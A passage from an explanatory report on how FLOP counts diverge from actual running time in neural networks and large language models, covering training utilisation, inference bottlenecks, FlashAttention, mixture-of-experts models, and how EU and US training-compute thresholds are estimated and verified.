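The two LLaVA rows exaggerate the mismatch because their FLOP counts cover only processing the input, while their running times also include generating the answer.

### The case for the count

Barba Roque and Cruz point out that counting operations during development, unlike measuring time or energy, requires no special software or direct access to the machine. The count also stays the same from year to year, as Schwartz and colleagues wanted. ResNet-50 has 4.1 billion multiply-adds in both the 2020 and the 2023 comparisons above, but its speed rose from 536 to 959 images per second because the GPU, batch size and software changed. Published counts can still differ, since Ma and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 3.8 billion, perhaps for a slightly different version.

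Within one family, networks with higher FLOP counts usually run slower. On the P40, each EfficientNet from B1 to B7 had a higher count and ran slower than the one before it, but the two did not grow in proportion. B7 has 95 times the FLOP count of B0 and took 32 times as long per image. Dehghani and colleagues also found that most efficiency measures agree among variants of one design, except when deeper variants are compared with wider ones. Among their vision transformers with different patch sizes, time per image rose with FLOP count, from 0.11 milliseconds at 0.93 billion FLOP to 7.17 milliseconds at 78.5 billion.

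Lavin goes further and argues that low-count networks are slow largely because libraries run them one layer at a time. He wrote GPU programs that compute a whole block of layers together and keep the intermediate results in fast on-chip memory. With the same FLOP counts, these programs were 3 to 5.4 times as fast as PyTorch's compiler on blocks like those in EfficientNet, and 4.5 to 14.2 times as fast on another type of block. ConvFirst, a network he designed around these programs, ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy. He did not write such programs for every block, so the fourfold figure probably includes some estimates.

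On this view, a timing depends on the software as well as the network, so a researcher who relies on it may discard a good design that nobody has optimised yet. By a roofline calculation, ConvFirst could reach at most 36 percent of the A5000's peak speed when run layer by layer, and 97 percent with the combined programs. Dehghani and colleagues also worry that methods which seem fast attract more users and therefore more optimisation. But Lavin had to write his programs by hand for one GPU, and anyone running the network now with standard software gets the slower speed. The FLOP count is therefore more useful for estimating how fast a design could become, and a timing for choosing a network to use today.

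### What a fair comparison should report

The most useful result is a plot of accuracy against running time measured on a named chip, with several sizes of each network. It should cover both single inputs and large batches, because the ranking of the networks can change with batch size, and it should state the number format and software versions. Trędowicz and colleagues found that speeds varied by a few percent between jobs, so they timed competing methods within the same job. They also checked whether their conclusions held if they required their own method to be 10 percent faster than each competitor, in case a better implementation of the competitor existed.

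Networks also need comparable training for the comparison to be fair. Bello and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-200 from 79.0 to 82.2 percent by changing only how they trained it. A new network with a modern training recipe can therefore beat an old one with its original recipe even if the new design is no better.

The FLOP count should appear beside the measured running time, with a note on whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Lavin plots the time the network would take at full utilisation beside the measured time, so that readers can see how much time better software might save. Peak memory use also matters on phones and smaller devices, and parameter count doesn't predict it. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which MobileNetV2 was 4.6 times smaller than ResNet-18 but had 1.8 times the peak memory use.

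Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting and plotting every available measure rather than singling one out. They accept that nobody can time a network on all possible hardware, and ask researchers to limit their efficiency claims to the exact set-up they tested.

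## How far do FLOP counts and time diverge in large language models?

Developers of large language models usually estimate their training compute with a short formula, which EU guidance on AI models also uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices. Each token passes through every matrix once, so each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass therefore takes 2 × P operations per token, and the backward pass takes about twice that, or 4 × P.

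GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for its training, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

The formula leaves out the part of attention that uses no weights, in which the model compares each token with the other tokens in the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds a term for it and counts, per training token,

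6 × P + 12 × layers × width × text length

Width is the number of values that describe each token. P excludes the table that turns tokens into numbers, because the model only looks values up in it. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The attention term adds about 8 percent to its count for texts of 8,192 tokens, and is larger than the rest of the count for texts of 131,072 tokens.

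The formula also ignores repeated work. To save memory, many training programs discard the results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass, so a step takes about four forward passes' worth of arithmetic instead of three. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model trained this way on 256 GPUs. The model's reported utilisation rose from 26 to 33 percent once the count included the extra pass, and the chips' counters measured 34 percent.

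### Model FLOP utilisation

The usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips is model FLOP utilisation, which spread after Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM:

model FLOP utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

LLaMA 65B, which Meta trained on Nvidia A100s, processed about 380 tokens per second on each GPU. At 6 × 65 billion operations per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 47.5 percent of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. This count includes only the operations that the model's design requires, not recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46 percent, probably because it also counts the attention term.

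PaLM reached 46 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Several developers have published values for later models. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system at ByteDance, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's largest Llama 3 model. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token.

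| Model | Parameters | Chips | Model FLOP utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 2,048 A100 | 49% | *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* |
| ByteDance test model | 175 billion | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | Up to 16,000 H100 | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
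| Mixture-of-experts test model | 352 billion | Increasing number of GPUs | 32%, falling to 28% | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| Beam | 501 billion, 23 billion active | 6,144 GB300 | 21% at steady speed, 18% on average | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The percentage of peak speed that developers report depends on which peak they use. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, the H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s each. That is 56 percent of the 989 trillion that Nvidia advertises, but 70 percent of 794.5 trillion, an estimate of the fastest an H100 can multiply matrices.

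A large part of the loss comes from communication. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split the weight tables, the layers or both among many GPUs, which then have to exchange results. If they split the layers into stages, the later stages have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and the earlier ones run out of work at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the idle share as

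(groups of GPUs − 1) ÷ (stages per group × number of small batches)

With four groups, two stages per group and ten small batches, the idle share is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent. Adding GPUs can increase this share. In *MegaScale-MoE*, the total batch size stayed fixed as the number of GPUs grew, so each pipeline had fewer small batches and a larger idle share.

Steps that contribute almost nothing to the FLOP count can also slow training. Reflection's engineers found that one normalisation program occupied so many of the GPU's cores that the programs for exchanging data had to wait. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10 percent. Jiang and colleagues found GPUs idle at the start of each step while the CPUs prepared data, and moved that preparation to the end of the previous step. One slow GPU can hold up thousands of others, because they all have to finish a step before the next one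 starts.

Model FLOP utilisation leaves out the time lost to failures. Training of Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unexpectedly, yet Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Beam's first training stage needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. Half of the restarts took more than 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, and the GPUs typically needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of their usual speed. Only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, partly because Reflection used the machines for something else for 1.7 days.

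For Beam, dividing the FLOP count by the GPUs' peak speed underestimates the training time almost eightfold. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6,144 GPUs have a combined peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and would need 2.8 days at that speed. At 18 percent utilisation the run would take 15.5 days. With 77 percent of the time productive, the estimate rises to about 20 days, close to the actual 21.9.

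Beam's utilisation fell to 13.7 percent in a later stage with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 percent with texts of up to 512,000. Some of that fall probably comes from Reflection's FLOP count, which omits the arithmetic in attention that doesn't use weights. That arithmetic was about 2 percent of the total in the first stage but grows with text length.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

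A trained language model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The FLOP count per token is nearly the same in both phases.

The weights of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, occupy 144 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) gives a peak speed of 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s for the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and *LatentMoE* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for the GB200 version. On this chip, the 2 × 72 billion operations needed to generate one token take 0.064 milliseconds at peak speed, but reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds.

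The table gives the shortest possible times under the roofline model, for prompts and earlier text of 1,000 tokens per request. It leaves out the arithmetic in attention that doesn't use the model's weights, which would add less than 2 percent.

| Task | Arithmetic | Reading from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 1,000-token prompt | 64 ms | 18 ms |
| Write one token for one request | 0.064 ms | 18 ms |
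| Write one token for each of 64 requests | 4.1 ms | 20.6 ms |

Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip processes a prompt, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates answers, whether for one request or 64 at once. A prompt token takes 0.064 milliseconds, while a token in a single answer takes 18 milliseconds, 281 times as long for the same FLOP count. With 64 requests together, the chip generates about 56 times as many tokens per second as with one, and each user waits only slightly longer for the next token. Even then, the arithmetic units are busy only a fifth of the time.

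For very short prompts, as for answers, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. A prompt of 64 tokens needs only about 4 milliseconds of arithmetic. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, also found that memory bandwidth matters more for prompts of this length. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a later model family, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when reading.

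In the table's last row, reading from memory takes longer because of the cached context. To avoid processing the whole text again for each new token, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and reads them back. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts this cache at 328 kilobytes per token of text for Qwen2.5-72B, 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses it.

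All requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the time spent reading cache for each new token. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the chip reads 2.6 gigabytes of cache per new token, which takes 0.33 milliseconds, five times as long as the arithmetic. Above about 1,600 tokens, reading the cache alone takes longer than the arithmetic.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention during text generation at any batch size, while *SPAD* found that large batches can make arithmetic the bottleneck in generation. Text length may explain the apparent conflict. With short texts, most memory traffic comes from reading the weights, and a large enough batch shares each read among many texts. With long texts, most of it comes from the cache, which the texts in a batch don't share.

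Extra arithmetic can save time because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Reflection released a small companion model that predicts the next seven tokens, which Beam then checks in a single pass. On a set of school maths problems, Beam processed eight tokens per pass and kept an average of 5.88. This took about a third more arithmetic per token kept, not counting the small model's work, but Beam generated text three times as fast for a single request. On general conversation, it kept an average of 4.11 tokens per pass, which nearly doubled the arithmetic per token kept, but generation was still almost twice as fast.

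### Faster attention with more operations

Attention was an early case where fewer operations did not save time. Standard attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Many approximate methods reduce this growth to nearly linear, but *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that many of them were no faster in practice.

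FlashAttention computes attention with less memory traffic. Standard programs write the table of attention scores to main memory, read it back to turn each row into proportions that add up to 1, then write the result and read it again. FlashAttention calculates the scores in small blocks that fit in the fast on-chip memory and never writes the whole table to main memory. Because the proportions depend on every score in the row, it keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and rescales the earlier results as new blocks come in. In the backward pass it recalculates the scores instead of reading them from memory, which adds operations.

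The group timed both versions on an A100 with GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but takes less than a fifth of the time, and it gives the same answer apart from rounding. At the A100's peak speed, the arithmetic in either version would take about a quarter of a millisecond, while moving the 40.3 gigabytes that standard attention reads and writes takes at least 20 milliseconds. For texts of up to 512 tokens, FlashAttention was faster than every approximate method tested. Some approximate methods were faster beyond about 1,000 tokens, where they saved enough operations to matter.

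The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100, but Zadouri and colleagues found that other parts of the chip had not sped up as much. Turning attention scores into proportions requires an exponential for every score, and each group of cores still calculates only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. For a block of 128 × 128 scores with 128 numbers per head, the matrix multiplications come to 8.4 million operations and take 1,024 cycles. The 16,384 exponentials also take 1,024 cycles. The usual FLOP count leaves out the exponentials, even though each one takes as long as 512 of the operations it includes.

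FlashAttention-4 calculates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary multiply-add units, which can run at the same time as the exponential circuits. It moves only part of the work because each exponential takes longer this way and uses more of the chip's fastest storage. The program reached up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, 71 percent of the B200's peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further 7.3 percent increase in average speed across 24 test cases. Most of the changes reduce the work of normalising the scores and moving numbers around the chip. The forward pass in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens became 1.5 percent slower.

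The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention brings only modest gains on older GPUs, which have less on-chip memory.

### Number precision

Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does, but chips do the 4-bit multiplication much faster. *LatentMoE* lists a peak of 10 quadrillion FLOP/s for the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic, more than four times the 16-bit figure for the B200. Storing the weights of Qwen2.5-72B in 8 bits instead of 16 also cuts the time to read them from 18 to 9 milliseconds without changing the FLOP count.

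Utilisation figures also depend on which precision's peak speed they are measured against. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on Nvidia's GB200, which supports 8-bit arithmetic in training. That is 47 percent of the 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, but only about 23 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Beam trained mainly in 16-bit numbers, and its 21 percent is a share of the 16-bit peak. Comparing 47 percent with 21 percent therefore exaggerates how much better the DeepSeek-V3 run used its chips.

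A single training run usually mixes number formats. Beam keeps some sensitive steps in 32 bits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) uses an 8-bit format for many matrix products but converts the numbers back to 16 bits to calculate how the experts' weights should change. The total FLOP count adds these operations together even though they take different amounts of time.

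### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model, such as the Switch Transformer, contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a layer has 128 experts and each token uses four. The FLOP count therefore depends on the parameters each token uses, not all the stored ones, so P in the training estimate has to count only these active parameters.

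| Model | Stored parameters | Active per token | Stored ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23.4 billion | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

Estimating Beam's training compute from its stored parameters instead of its active ones would give a figure 21 times too high. The number of active parameters can also vary within a model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash activates 16 billion parameters when generating text and 8 billion when reading a prompt, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

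Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per training token and the dense Llama 405B at 2,448 billion. The savings in time are smaller, partly because some of the work depends on how many parameters the model stores. GPUs have to store every expert, combine the updates to its weights and apply them, whether or not a given token used it. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, adding experts reduced the number of tokens processed per second although the useful work per token hardly changed. The GPUs also have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back, which took about 15 percent of the running time in one of the group's tests, on four GPUs.

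Models trained on the same hardware for the same time can complete different amounts of computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) trained four mixture-of-experts configurations on 64 GPUs. One reached 84 percent of the best configuration's utilisation and another reached 69 percent, so the first did about 1.2 times as much model computation as the second in the same hardware time.

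Batching also helps less when a mixture-of-experts model generates text. If 156 tokens pass through a dense layer together on an A100, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) gives the example of a model that sends each token to two of eight experts. Each expert then receives 39 of the 156 tokens on average, and GPU utilisation in these layers falls to 25 percent at best.

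When a batch is large enough to involve every expert in a model, the chips read all the stored weights but calculate with only the active ones for each token. The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck is therefore larger than a dense model's by the ratio of stored to active parameters. On a chip like the B200, it is about 281 tokens for a dense model and about 6,000 for Beam, even before counting the cached context. A single request avoids this extra reading, because the chip needs to read only the experts that each token uses.

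### What α-FLOPs leaves out

The formula by Asperti and colleagues accounts for part of this gap. With tokens in place of positions and the parameters fitted on the T2000, α is 1 for a single token and 0.022 for 1,000 tokens. The formula therefore predicts that a token in a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1/46 of the time of a token generated for a single answer, while the roofline estimate for the B200 is 1/281. Refitting β could correct that difference.

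Refitting the formula can't account for effects it has no term for. In attention, the chip multiplies two matrices that both come from the text, so tokens share no weights and the correction for shared weights doesn't apply. The formula also predicts the same time for a new token whether the text before it has 100 tokens or 8,000. On the B200, reading the cache takes 0.004 milliseconds per request at 100 tokens and 0.33 milliseconds at 8,000.

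A FLOP count also leaves out the links between chips, although they can determine the speed of a large model. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the speed of DeepSeek-V3 on a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way there and two on the way back. The total is about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds to move over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek runs two half-batches in turn, so each of the 61 layers takes twice that time, and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. With Nvidia's faster links of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit rises to about 1,200, although the model does the same arithmetic for each token.

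## Does the mismatch affect legal limits on training compute?

The gap between FLOP counts and running time mostly doesn't affect laws on AI, because they use training compute to identify models that are likely to be powerful, not to predict how long training takes. A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, but the training itself stays legal. The gap does matter when a developer calculates training compute from GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran), because the result depends on how close the GPUs came to their peak speed, which varies widely.

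### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. It also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it stayed below the threshold.

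The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can still qualify.

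The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevents developers from lowering their totals by doing some of the arithmetic in integer formats. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.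 A state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations. A federal reporting rule with the same threshold ended in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had created it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods for estimating training compute. The architecture-based method uses the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula doesn't include running time. The 6 counts each multiply-add as two operations, so a developer who uses the formula can't halve the total by counting each one as a single operation.

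The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of GPUs, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak FLOP/s of each GPU, and U their average utilisation.

Developers may use either method or another one, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above it. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

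For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes generating training text with another model, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If the two models are the same size, writing a token takes about 2 × P operations and training on one takes 6 × P. The 100 samples then need 200 units of computation and training on the ten needs 60, so the total is more than four times the training alone. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety tests, the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model imitates, and calculations repeated to save memory.

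The 6 × P × D formula works well for most dense language models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, tested it on Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of 6 percent. Meta used very long texts for only about 5 percent of the training.

The guidelines' test for when the formula is safe appears to contain a mistake, though. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. For a text of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, and any language model has far more parameters than that. Yet for Llama 3 405B at this length, the attention arithmetic that the formula omits exceeds the arithmetic it includes. The test would make sense if it used the model's width instead of its number of parameters.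 Llama's width is 16,384, only 1.5 times 10,900, so the model would correctly fail the test.

### How utilisation enters the estimate

The hardware-based method converts time into FLOP, so U has to account for everything that makes running time a poor match for the FLOP count. The guidelines define U only as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" achieved. A developer could take this to mean the share of time the GPU is busy, which is the figure monitoring tools show. If the GPUs are busy 95 percent of the time but average 40 percent of their peak speed, that reading makes the estimate about 2.4 times too high.

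Erben and colleagues define U as achieved speed divided by peak speed, and say that it is typically between 20 and 60 percent in language model training. A developer who assumes 50 percent without measuring could overestimate the training compute by a factor of 2.5 or underestimate it by a sixth. The 30 percent margin covers only the underestimate.

Even a measured U can be too high for this purpose, because the chips' own counters include calculations repeated to save memory, which the guidelines exclude. In the 256-GPU training run described in the previous section, including the repeated work raised utilisation from 26 to 33 percent. That would raise the estimate by 27 percent, nearly the whole margin.

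U and H also have to refer to the same number format. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 47 percent is a share of the 16-bit peak, so multiplying it by the 8-bit peak would double the result. The guidelines don't specify which format's peak speed to use. For GPUs that work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend the peak for the smallest format, and accept that the estimate may be too high.

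The safest value for U is model FLOP utilisation, the measure that most developers publish. It already divides by the GPUs' combined peak speed, N × H, so N and H cancel out of the hardware formula:

C = L × tokens per second × FLOP per token

Training time multiplied by tokens per second is the number of training tokens, D, and each token takes about 6 × P FLOP, where P is the number of parameters, so the result is again 6 × P × D. A developer who knows the utilization, U, exactly has already counted the operations and learns nothing new from the hardware-based method. The method is useful mainly when U comes from another source, such as chip counters or a typical value, and any error in U then carries over into the estimate.

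Those errors can put a model on the wrong side of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In the 21.9 days of Beam's first training stage, Reflection's GPUs would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Assuming 50 percent utilisation gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The architecture-based method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Any assumed utilisation above about 38 percent would put Beam over the threshold, and Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model. Beam's actual average was about 12 percent, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and the run lost time to failures and other interruptions.

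### Model H in the Commission's guidelines

The two methods seem to disagree by a factor of ten in one case in the guidelines. To justify the 10²³ threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight small models. One of them, Model H, is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory. The Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent, and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

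The guidelines don't name the model, but these details match the model card of Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a small language model from 2024. The card lists 370,000 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU, 1.23 billion parameters and training on "up to" 9 trillion tokens. Both methods can therefore be applied to it:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based | 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
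| Architecture-based | 6 × 1.23 billion parameters × 9 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²² FLOP |

The hardware-based estimate is 6.6 times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the architecture-based estimate is a third below that threshold. If the architecture-based estimate is right, the GPUs ran at about 5 percent of their peak speed, or less if Meta used fewer than 9 trillion tokens. That is far below the usual range for language models.

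The true figure may lie in between, because Meta made this model by pruning, or cutting down, a larger network and then training it to imitate the outputs of two bigger Llama models. If the 370,000 hours include work on the network before pruning, the formula misses that work, since it uses only the final parameter count. Producing the bigger models' outputs probably doesn't explain the gap, because the card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for that in a separate column. The match between Model H and Llama 3.2 1B is also an inference from the published details.

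The choice of method probably makes no legal difference for this model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. That rule would not cover a similar model trained from scratch, so the method could determine whether that model counts as general-purpose.

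The 10²³ threshold doesn't depend on Model H, although the architecture-based figure would move that model from the highest of the eight estimates to the lowest. Model B, an image generator, is the only other model whose compute the Commission estimated from GPU-hours, and its estimate would fall below 10²³ at any utilisation under 46 percent. But the Commission used the architecture-based method for the remaining six, and five of those estimates are above 10²³.

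### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. The two normally agree to within a factor of two, and the group would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. The estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 9.9, with no sign of dishonesty, so a fixed cut-off could wrongly flag honest developers who use unusual training methods.

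The comparison can also miss dishonest developers. If a developer calculates U from its own token count, the two estimates will agree even if that count is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the regulator gets the GPU-hours from someone else and checks whether the implied utilisation is plausible. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud providers, who already record customers' usage for billing. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

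Regulators have no independent measurement of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the American, British and European approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would then take about four more years for enough chips to have them.

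A meter would also count different operations from those the guidelines count. It would record the operations the chip executes, including repeated calculations and perhaps the zeros that pad out a matrix, so its reading could be well above 6 × P × D. Electricity use is an even rougher guide, because an inspector would have to convert energy into running time and then running time into FLOP, and the second conversion again requires U.

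### Why a corrected count would suit these laws badly

α-FLOPs would bring the count closer to running time, but that would make it worse for this purpose. A model's capabilities depend on its design, its data and the amount of training, and hardly at all on the chip that did the arithmetic. α does depend on the chip. For a dense layer that processes thousands of tokens together, it is close to its lower limit, which is 1/48 with the parameters fitted on the Quadro T2000 and 1/234 with those fitted on the RTX 4090. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would come to 2.1 × 10²⁴ α-FLOPs by the first set of parameters and 4.3 × 10²³ by the second.

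Nobody trains large models on either card, but data-centre chips would need their own parameters too. A developer could then bring a model under the threshold by training it on a different chip. The threshold would also have to change whenever someone refitted the formula. Barba Roque and Cruz had trouble refitting it, so regulators and developers could argue for a long time about the right parameters.

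The same objection applies to adjusting for precision. Erben and colleagues show how this could be done for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights. By their energy figures, an operation in BitNet uses a thirty-eighth of the energy of a 16-bit one, so 6 × P × D would become 0.16 × P × D. A BitNet model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would then count as only 2.6 × 10²³. The energy figures are for chips made with one manufacturing process, so the factor would change with the hardware. Counting all operations equally avoids this problem, but it overstates how much useful computation low-precision training does if each low-precision operation contributes less to the result.

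Running time does matter for one purpose of the thresholds. Erben and colleagues list cost tracking as an advantage of training compute, because it means the rules fall on the developers with the most money. But a developer at 20 percent utilisation needs three times as many GPU-hours for the same number of FLOP as one at 60 percent, so FLOP is a loose guide to cost. SB 53 doesn't rely on FLOP to identify the wealthiest developers, since it has a separate revenue test.

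### Does training compute predict capability?

The case for the thresholds depends on a link between training compute and what a model can do. Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, made that case with Leonie Koessler in 2024. They cite an analysis of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, in which models trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be measured, and outsiders can check it at least roughly without seeing the model.

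The evidence is weaker for specific abilities. Erben and colleagues say that compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent but is unreliable for any single task. Training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, can also improve a model a lot with little compute. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on this later training, and Erben and colleagues admit that they wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier.

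In the best-known critique of compute thresholds, published in 2024, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept this, but reply that the threshold only has to catch the largest models because the European Commission can designate a smaller one as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. That reply is convincing for the EU, where the threshold triggers a presumption of systemic risk and officials can act without it, but less convincing for a law that relies on the threshold alone.

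Hooker also objected that policies don't specify how to count the operations of compressed models and newer designs. Erben and colleagues answer that the hardware-based method gives a reliable figure for any design. But the method is only as reliable as the value used for U, which varies with the design, as the earlier examples show. For Beam, the architecture-based method is better if P includes only the active parameters. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters and recommend the formula only for some dense models, so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to know to adjust it.

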